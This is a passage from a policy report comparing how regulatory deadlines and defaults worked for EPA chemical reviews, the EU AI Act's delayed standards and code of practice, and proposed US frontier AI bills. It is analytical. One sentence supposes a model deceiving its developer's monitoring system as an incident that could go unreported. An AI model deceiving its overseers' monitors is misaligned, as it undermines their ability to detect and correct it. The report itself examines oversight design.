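Dropping a chemical from review could be reasonable, since staff screened the notices and many new chemicals closely resemble old ones. But the EPA didn't have to record a finding that a dropped chemical was safe, so outsiders couldn't tell whether staff had found it harmless or had too little data to identify a concern.

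### Chemicals that wait

On 22 June 2016 Congress reversed the default. A company must now wait until the EPA has decided whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the EPA must reach a finding on every notice. If it lacks the information to judge, it must restrict the chemical or require tests. Under the old act, a lack of information usually helped the company. The time limit stayed at 90 days, with an extension of up to 90 more.

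The EPA says the change increased its workload about fivefold. That is probably a little high, because staff had already been screening the other 80 percent, but a written finding that has to survive a lawsuit takes far longer than a screening. By 1 April 2025 the EPA had finished with 2,267 notices under the new law:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
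| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Blocked until the company supplies tests, or prohibited | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

Excluding withdrawals, more than half of the chemicals were restricted, compared with at most a fifth before 2016. Some chemicals that the old system let through would presumably be restricted today. But the two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the new law also changed the standard and companies may be submitting different chemicals. Outright refusals are very rare. Ten of the 23 blocked notices date from fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court cancelled nine of those ten orders.

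Requiring the EPA to make a finding did not determine what it would find. In fiscal year 2019, under President Trump, the EPA allowed 267 chemicals without restrictions and 79 with them. In 2023, under President Biden, it allowed 20 without restrictions and 86 with them. The chemicals can't have changed enough in four years to explain the difference.

### The queue

The EPA had 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. The EPA has also been missing the separate 30-day limit for small-volume products, which a company makes in amounts of no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. The backlog of both kinds was 571 on 1 June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). That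 was down from 584 in January but the same as the EPA's own count on 1 January 2025.

Companies cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the EPA's 427 open full notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Companies also often send new data after the EPA has finished an assessment, which staff then have to revise. In the six months to March 2025, nearly a third of the assessments that staff completed were revisions. The Council's figure of 453 is close to the EPA's total for all open notices a year earlier, so it may include notices that were waiting for a company to act.

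Even so, the EPA wasn't keeping up with full notices. Over the same six months it received 84 and finished 72. But it finished 102 applications for small-volume and other exemptions while receiving 95.

The wait harms others besides the companies. A factory that can't get a new solvent keeps using the old one, which may be worse for its workers. Most chemicals already on the market in 1976 never went through this review. The Council cites materials for computer chips and batteries as examples, and warns that companies will develop new chemicals abroad.

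Companies sent the EPA 192 notices in fiscal year 2024, down from 450 in 2017. The Council blames uncertainty about review times. The sharpest fall, from 413 notices to 202, came in fiscal year 2019, and the EPA had raised its fee from $2,500 to $16,000 at the start of that year. Some companies probably filed early to avoid the increase, and the fee may have discouraged others. The queue stayed long even though the EPA was receiving less than half as many notices.

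Campaigners, for their part, complain that the EPA approves too much under the new system. In August 2026 two groups sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*. Under the old act, the EPA usually made no finding that they could challenge.

### What money did to each system

| | Drugs since 1992 | Chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 |
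|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | 90 days, or up to 180 | 90 days, or up to 180 |
| If the agency is late | The company waits | The company may start production | The company waits |
| Who bears the delay | The company and patients | People exposed to the chemical | The company and its customers |
| Staff and fees | Fees helped pay for many more reviewers | Staff examined about a fifth of chemicals in depth | Far more findings to write, without staff to match |
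| Main failure | A possible rush before the goal date | Products sold without a finding | A long queue |

Drug and chemical companies face the same default today, since neither can sell a new product until the agency decides. The FDA usually decides on time and the EPA hardly ever does, and money explains much of the difference. Congress gave the FDA fees and staff along with its review goals. In 2016 it required the EPA to make more findings without giving it enough staff to write them, and told it to refund a company's fee when a decision was late. The refunds penalize lateness, but they also take money from an office that is late because it is understaffed. The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

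An agency that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason to keep them happy. Fees also don't guarantee staffing, because an administration can still dismiss employees. The FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025, more than one in six, including senior people in drug safety and approval. The medical review *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* warned that the cuts could slow drug reviews.

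A staff shortage is easier to see when an agency must decide on every application than when approval is the default. Before 2016, new chemicals were approved by default, so an overworked EPA produced no queue and few companies had reason to complain. People exposed to an unexamined chemical might not find out for years, if ever. Now that the EPA must make a decision, the shortage shows up as hundreds of overdue notices, and an industry association publishes the count. Congress is more likely to hear about these delays than about a chemical that should never have been sold, because companies have lobbyists and know exactly what the delays cost them.

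The same would be true of AI. A proposal now before Congress would let developers release a model if its government evaluation is late. An office with too few testers would then appear to be on schedule even if it had tested nothing. Making developers wait for the evaluation would be safer only if the office could keep up. A chemical is still worth selling after a year's wait, but a frontier model might be out of date, so AI developers would press Congress much harder than chemical makers to end the wait.

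Harm would also be harder to undo. A company can withdraw a drug from pharmacies, as the makers of 11 drugs in the FDA staff's study did, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back.

Congress could adopt a compromise modeled on the separate review for small-volume chemicals. If the office was late in evaluating a model, the developer could offer it to a limited number of customers, on its own servers, until the office finished. The developer would earn some revenue and could still switch the model off if the tests went badly.

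## The European Union's AI Act and its late standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 said that makers of many high-risk AI systems would have to meet a list of safety requirements from 2 August 2026. The EU expected two private bodies to publish technical standards showing how to meet them. The bodies had one of the main standards ready in time, and six days before the requirements were due to take effect, a new law postponed them to December 2027. For large general-purpose models, developers could help write a code of practice, and the European Commission could impose its own rules if the code wasn't ready by August 2025. The code was published in time.

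### Duties in the law, detail in the standards

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts an AI use as high-risk if it can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Its *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or denies people loans, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let people supervise them. Many of the requirements are general. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so a company selling CV-sorting software can't learn from the act how many good candidates it may wrongly reject.

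Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. These are European technical standards that the European Commission requests, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrical standards, write the standards for the AI Act. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21, and national standards bodies comment on its drafts. The presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the finished text and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in some other way, but then they have to prove that they comply.

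The act's own requirements were therefore the default. Without standards, companies would still have had to follow them from August 2026, guessing what "appropriate" meant and risking fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. American mortgage lenders faced a similar default, with vague requirements and heavy liability, and their regulator finished its main rule 11 days early.

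In Europe, the AI Act's deadline put pressure on companies but hardly any on the standards writers, CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies. Their own deadline was in the Commission's request, not in the act, and companies waiting for the standards had no agency to sue for missing it.

### One standard finished

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. In June 2025, it revised the request and extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The list below comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority.

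| Subject | Question the standard should answer | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | How should a company organise its work to comply? | In legal effect since 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | How does a maker find and reduce a system's risks? | In development |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Which events must a system record? | In development |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | What must the maker tell the user? | In development |
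| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | How can a person supervise the system and step in? | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision (prEN 18281) | How should testers measure it? | In development |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | How should a maker protect a system from attack? | In development |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | How should a maker measure and limit it? | In development |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | What makes training and test data good enough? | In development |
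| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | How does an assessor check all this? | In development |

The logging work may be close to done, since StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an international standard on logging as a final draft.

CEN and CENELEC approved the finished standard in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and published it in July. It took legal effect after a Commission decision in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 18 months after the original due date. The standard sets out how a company in any sector should define, run and maintain its quality management system (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, helped write it. The standard mainly covers company procedures,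 and there is still only a draft standard on how to measure bias.

### Why they were late

The Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the final act, so JTC 21 began work while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still rewriting the requirements. After they finished, JTC 21 had about nine months before the first deadline.

The subject was also new to standards writers. Engineers have long known how to test whether a toaster gives electric shocks, but there was no agreed test for whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. JTC 21 works by consensus, so its experts have to answer comments from many countries before finishing a text. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national officials, covered consensus building, the quality of national comments and support for new experts.

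A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that let JTC 21 skip the vote if the enquiry went well and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the committee also paused its other AI projects and moved drafting into small groups. A month later ETUC described a new delivery calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

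These measures resemble the interim final rules that American agencies issue when they are short of time, because companies may have to use a text before its drafters have dealt with the objections. Small groups work faster, but they have fewer seats for unions and consumer organisations.

The committee's membership matters more than usual here because companies that send experts to it gain if the duties start late. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but outsiders have trouble checking. According to the European Ombudsman, a group studying the process pressed the Commission in late 2024 and early 2025 about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. The group later complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for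 AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman asks the Commission to improve matters.

### How the date moved

In July 2025, large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman publicly ruled one out. On 19 November, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay.

| High-risk systems | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
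|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI used for safety in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

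Under the proposal, a Commission decision would have triggered the duties, with the last date in each row as the backstop. For example, if the Commission had declared the support for hiring software adequate on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September, three months before the backstop. Without a decision, they would have started on 2 December.

The idea made sense because no company would have had to comply before it knew how. But nobody could have planned for a start date that depended on when a committee finished and when the Commission chose to act, and six months is short notice for a company that has to redesign a product. The trigger would also have let slow standards writing delay the law's requirements, up to the backstop date.

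Parliament and the Council kept the backstop dates and dropped the trigger. The preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late standards, guidance and national authorities as reasons for the new dates, but does not explain why they dropped the trigger. According to Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty, which fixed dates prevent better than a trigger. Companies thus got the latest dates in the Commission's plan and no risk of an earlier start.

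The negotiators had their own deadline, because the old duties would begin on 2 August 2026 if they failed to agree. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first amendments on 26 March. Talks ran past late April over the rules for AI in regulated products, while pressure grew to finish before August (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, and took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*).

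The EPA had postponed permit applications for toxic air pollution in much the same way, 40 days before they were due, but it relied on loose wording in a statute. The EU legislature could amend the AI Act itself, so no wording in the Act could have prevented the postponement. Waivers for individual companies might have helped. The American waste ban of 1984 survived its deadline partly because the EPA could grant them. The AI Act had no such waivers, so giving one company relief meant postponing the duties for all of them.

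The postponement will also have effects after 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Under the new regulation, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from launch. The exemption has a fixed end date, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for public authorities. Many other exemptions may not last long because software makers change their products often, but makers now have a reason to avoid significant design changes.

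### The fallback the Commission left unused

Under Article 41 of the act, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline in a request and it expects no usable standard within a reasonable period. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of compliance, and the Commission withdraws them once a proper standard replaces them.

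The missed deadline of August 2025 allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications, though it could have argued that standards were still on their way. It proposed a delay instead, and the preamble to the 2026 regulation lists common specifications among the supports that were late. The article on common specifications is weak because it permits the Commission to adopt them without requiring it to, and sets no deadline. Under the American food label law, by contrast, the FDA's drafts became binding automatically when the agency was late. The EU could have required the Commission to publish interim specifications, perhaps rough ones, by a date well before August 2026.

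The Commission would have struggled to write them, however, because it was late with its own work too. It missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk because it needed more time to take in comments, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-June, about six weeks before the duties were due to start (Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026)).

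The 2026 regulation does not change Article 41. It sets new deadlines for the Commission, such as 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products, but no consequences for missing them. It sets no date for the remaining standards. The preamble says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time".

### Was the delay justified?

The official justification for the delay is that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without protecting people much better. Parliament and the Council found that delays in standards and in national arrangements for assessing products had made the burden of compliance heavier than expected. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* interprets the delay as a sign that the systems needed for compliance were not mature enough. A company that didn't know in June whether its product was high-risk would have had little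 chance of finishing its paperwork by August.

Companies could still comply without standards, which are voluntary, and most makers of stand-alone systems assess their own products whether or not standards exist. The lack of standards is a more serious problem for some makers of regulated products, who may skip an outside assessor only if they have applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements. Without those, they would need assessors whom many countries had not yet appointed, though their duties weren't due to take effect until August 2027.

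The opposing view is that Brussels rewarded lateness. Companies that believed the spokesman and prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance early, while competitors that waited saved the money. BISI also calls the delay a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach that gives the technology sector breathing room. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a different criticism. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she concludes that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time", because she thinks the act requires too much of high-risk systems and the delay doesn't change that.

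Both sides have a point, because a start in August 2026 would have been chaotic and the delay did nothing to make the next start smoother. The EU could have kept some pressure on everyone by starting with the duties that companies can meet without a test method, such as keeping logs and putting a named person in charge of oversight, and postponing those on accuracy and bias.

The same problem could return in 2027. The quality management standard took about a year to get from its public enquiry to legal effect, even with the emergency measures. At that speed, any draft that has not reached its enquiry by early December 2026 will not have legal effect by 2 December 2027. Some companies will bet on a second postponement because the date has already moved once.

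### A code written under threat

A separate chapter of the act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers' duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025. The Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, and it points developers to a code of practice instead.

Article 56 required the Commission's AI Office to have the code ready by 2 May 2025. If the code could not be finished by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. Those rules would have bound every developer, whereas signing the code was voluntary. A developer that disliked regulation so had some reason to help finish a code it could influence.

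Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. That was 69 days after the target and 23 days before the Commission would have gained the power to impose rules, so the code was on time by the test in section 1. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

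That chapter covers the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. On evaluation, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer assesses at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and tries hard enough to bring out abilities that a determined misuser could find.
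3. It brings in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched and found nobody suitable.
4. It defines levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which are acceptable.
5. It reports the results and its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

The code therefore covers much of what an evaluation standard must contain, as described in section 1, and in more detail than any American federal text that binds developers. But developers set their own thresholds, which they must justify, so two companies can set different ones for the same danger. Several companies had published safety frameworks of this kind before the code existed, so the main change for them was probably having to explain their reasoning to a regulator.

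The threat of common rules probably helped the code arrive in time, but the code was also easier to write than the standards. Experts appointed by the AI Office could settle disputes themselves, while JTC 21 needed agreement among national bodies, and the code covered a handful of large developers instead of thousands of companies. The threat had a date, unlike Article 41, but the Commission was permitted, not required, to impose rules, and it might not have managed to write any quickly.

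Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Article 41 offers no alternative for now, because the Commission must first request standards, and it has not done so for these models.

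The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when it and national authorities began enforcing much of the act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments. The wording of the Code of Practice still needs explaining. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for risk.

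Campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to enforce the code in full. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask for the means to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. More inspectors would help establish whether a developer ran its tests properly, but they would find it harder to show that its threshold was too high, because the AI Office has no figure of its own for comparison.

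## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had published three rival proposals for regulating frontier AI developers, and a fourth had sat in a Senate committee for over a year. All of them depend on a government office to test models, license testers or write rules. If the office ran late, some would keep new models off the market, and others would let developers continue much as before. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing similar laws from its first day, but it set no fixed start date for outside checks on the largest developers.

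### The proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this is fast for Congress on any subject. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee.

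Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. According to press releases carried by Targeted News Service, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

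Companies have also made their own proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

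| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main dates and triggers | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Testing programme within 90 days, plan for permanent oversight within 360 | New models probably wait |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Rules within 180 days, developers' safety frameworks after one year, outside assessment one year after the first licence | Frameworks start anyway. Assessment and incident reports do not |
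| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Commerce can still halt a model, but developers may have no standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with approval before release | Approval of each model | New models wait |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Evaluation before release | The developer may release the model |

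Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### What the July bill asks of the Commerce Department

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

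A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how a company finds and limits catastrophic risks. The second would govern the licensing of independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess very large developers. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

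The bill requires ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. Two full White House reviews and a comment period would alone take longer than 180 days, so the Under Secretary would miss the deadline however quickly staff drafted the rules. The White House could speed up its reviews, or the agency could claim "good cause" to skip the comment period, but courts might not accept a 180-day deadline as tight enough to justify that. The office would also be new, and the bill sets no deadline for appointing its head.

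None of these rules has to set the threshold at which a developer must hold a model back. Developers would choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, and verifiers would propose their own methods when applying for a licence. Verifiers would then judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because the bill sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

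### The same law with three different agencies

The table below assumes that the July text becomes law on 1 March 2027. It gives the results if the agency meets every deadline, if it is two years late with everything it has to produce, and if it never acts. Because the bill sets no deadline for issuing a licence, the table also assumes that the first verifier gets one six months after the licensing rules come out.

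| What starts | Punctual agency | Two years late | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on state laws | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Developers' public report on each new model | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Incident reports to the Commerce Department | 28 August 2027 | 28 August 2029 | Never |
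| Minimum requirements for frameworks | 28 August 2027 | 28 August 2029 | Never |
| Published frameworks, yearly audits and disclosure statements | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| First verifier's licence | 28 February 2028 | 28 February 2030 | Never |
| Outside assessment of very large developers | 28 February 2029 | 28 February 2031 | Never |

A two-year delay would be shorter than the FDA's delay on its food safety rules. Even if the agency met its deadlines, the largest developers would not need an outside assessment until two years after enactment. If it licensed an assessor on the day it issued the rules, that date would move up only to 28 August 2028.

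### Frameworks, audits and a filing

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework by 1 March 2028, whether or not the agency had issued its rules. By default, the framework would cover nine subjects listed in the bill, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. If the agency were on time, it would issue rules for the contents of each part about six months before developers had to publish. If it were late, developers would decide the contents themselves and revise the framework when the rules arrived.

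The default is too mild to make developers want the rules. The leading companies already publish such frameworks, so they could meet the statutory list by lightly editing them, and few would send the Under Secretary test data to get stricter requirements sooner. Under the 1984 waste ban, by contrast, a company had nowhere to put its waste if no standard covered it.

Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting by 1 March 2028. The auditor would need expertise in the safety of frontier models and could have no financial ties to the developer. The developer would have to publish a redacted report. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, while the verifiers would judge whether the framework is good enough. So if the agency licensed no verifiers, a company could write a framework that promises very little, follow it, and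 pass every audit. The framework would also have to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risk, but the company would pick those outsiders and decide what they examine.

Under the bill's strictest wording, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model from 1 March 2028 without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. If the Under Secretary never designed the form or set the fee, a developer could send the listed facts in a letter, and a judge would be unlikely to shut the company down over it. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 percent of what a company at the bottom of the "large" category spends on AI in a year.

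Congress could have attached the same ban to the assessment, barring very large developers from releasing a model without a verifier's report. That would have given the companies with the most expertise a strong reason to get verifiers licensed.

### Incident reports without an inbox

Under section 4(h), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. It must use a reporting mechanism that the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up. Until that mechanism exists, a company would have a good defence for not reporting. CISA's unfinished rule has similarly delayed the duty to report cyberattacks.

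The dependence on agency action is easier to excuse for cyberattacks, because CISA still had to decide which organisations the law covered. The FRONTIER Act itself defines both the developers and the incidents, so an agency only has to set up a secure place to send the reports, which it can do without asking for public comments. Yet a slow agency could delay every report to the department for years by not setting one up. A sentence telling developers to send their reports to the Commerce Secretary in the meantime would have solved the problem.

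One reporting duty would take effect immediately. A developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the department would not hear about a model that deceived its developer's monitoring system without putting anyone in immediate danger.

Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These go through another mechanism the Under Secretary must build. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about unreleased models, so a delay in building this mechanism would keep more information from them than a delay affecting models already on sale.

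Delay could also weaken enforcement. The bill would let state attorneys general sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but only if they opt in under federal regulations. The Under Secretary "may" write those regulations but has no deadline, so nobody could sue over a missed one. Without them, enforcement would probably fall to the US Attorney General alone.

### Waiting for the first verifier

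Under section 5(b), very large developers must hire a verifier within one year of when the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The duty has no fallback start date, so an agency that opposed outside assessment could write the licensing rules on time but keep the duty from ever taking effect by rejecting every applicant.

An agency acting in good faith could also take a long time. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to keep the models it assesses at an acceptable level of risk. Methods for measuring some of those risks are still weak, so a careful official could doubt almost any plan. Refusing a licence is also safer for the official than granting one, because the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that the organisation verified turn out to be too risky, unless the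 organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The requirement could also take effect before there are enough verifiers. One small verifier with room for one client would start the clock for every very large developer, and a year later they would all need a verifier. The bill has nothing like the EPA's hazardous waste waivers for a company that can't find one.

The GAO would at least notice any delay in licensing, because it would have to report on the market for verifiers, including how many the government had licensed, within a year of enactment and annually after that. Would-be verifiers would also be well placed to sue. A safety group might struggle to show an injury, but a firm that had hired specialists and couldn't get a licence because no licensing rules existed would be losing money. It could ask a court to order the government to issue the rules,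 which have a deadline. It would have more trouble forcing a decision on its own application, because those decisions have no deadline.

Verifiers have a commercial interest in starting early, like the incinerator firms that wanted strict waste rules in the 1980s. But their industry is much smaller, and some may not want to sue the office that decides on their licences.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power does not depend on any rule. On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

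If the department has published methods for judging such risks, staff must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding for a final order. If it has published none, the Secretary can skip the assessment. Delay in publishing methods would therefore make orders quicker to issue, but it would leave the Secretary with less evidence to defend a final order in federal court, which could strike it down as arbitrary.

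This is the July bill's best protection against a late rulemaker, but the Secretary could choose not to use it, and no court could order its use. Another drawback is that, from the day of enactment, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and the government had given that reason for its export controls on two Anthropic models, it would have had to follow this procedure instead.

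### State laws that stop before federal duties start

Preemption is also a kind of default, because it decides what applies while the federal agency is still writing its rules. Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. The ban has no start date, so it would apply from enactment, whether or not the federal rules exist. It also has no end date.

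On the dates above, a state could lose its power to require incident reports on 1 March 2027, while the federal duty would begin in August 2027 at the earliest. For published frameworks, the gap would be a full year even if the agency met every deadline. If the agency never acted, developers would never have to report most incidents to the Commerce Department or hire a licensed verifier, and states could not step in. Companies that would otherwise have had to comply gain from the delay, and they gain more with each month it lasts.

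The size of the gap depends partly on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case existing state laws would survive. But the same sentence bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the ban also covers existing laws. A developer that wanted to stop complying with a state law could rely on the broader reading while the courts decided which was correct.

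The June draft went further and would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft was harmful on balance. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had similar objections but backed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal law would cover. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change left states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI.

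That change narrowed the subjects, but the July bill was worse in one respect because it dropped the time limit. With a three-year limit running from 1 March 2027, states could have started legislating again on 1 March 2030. If the federal agency was two years late, outside assessment would have begun a year after that. An end date also gives developers a reason to want a working federal system in place before states can legislate again.

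Supporters of immediate preemption can reply that a single national rule is worth having from the start and that developers shouldn't face several sets of duties because an agency is slow. They can add that few Republicans would vote for a bill without immediate preemption. The first argument is weak for the July bill, which would end the states' power over most of the subjects before any national rule covers them.

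Food companies got preemption on labeling only once the federal rule was complete. The July bill would have given AI developers preemption as soon as it was signed, before the Under Secretary had written anything.

### California's duties in the statute

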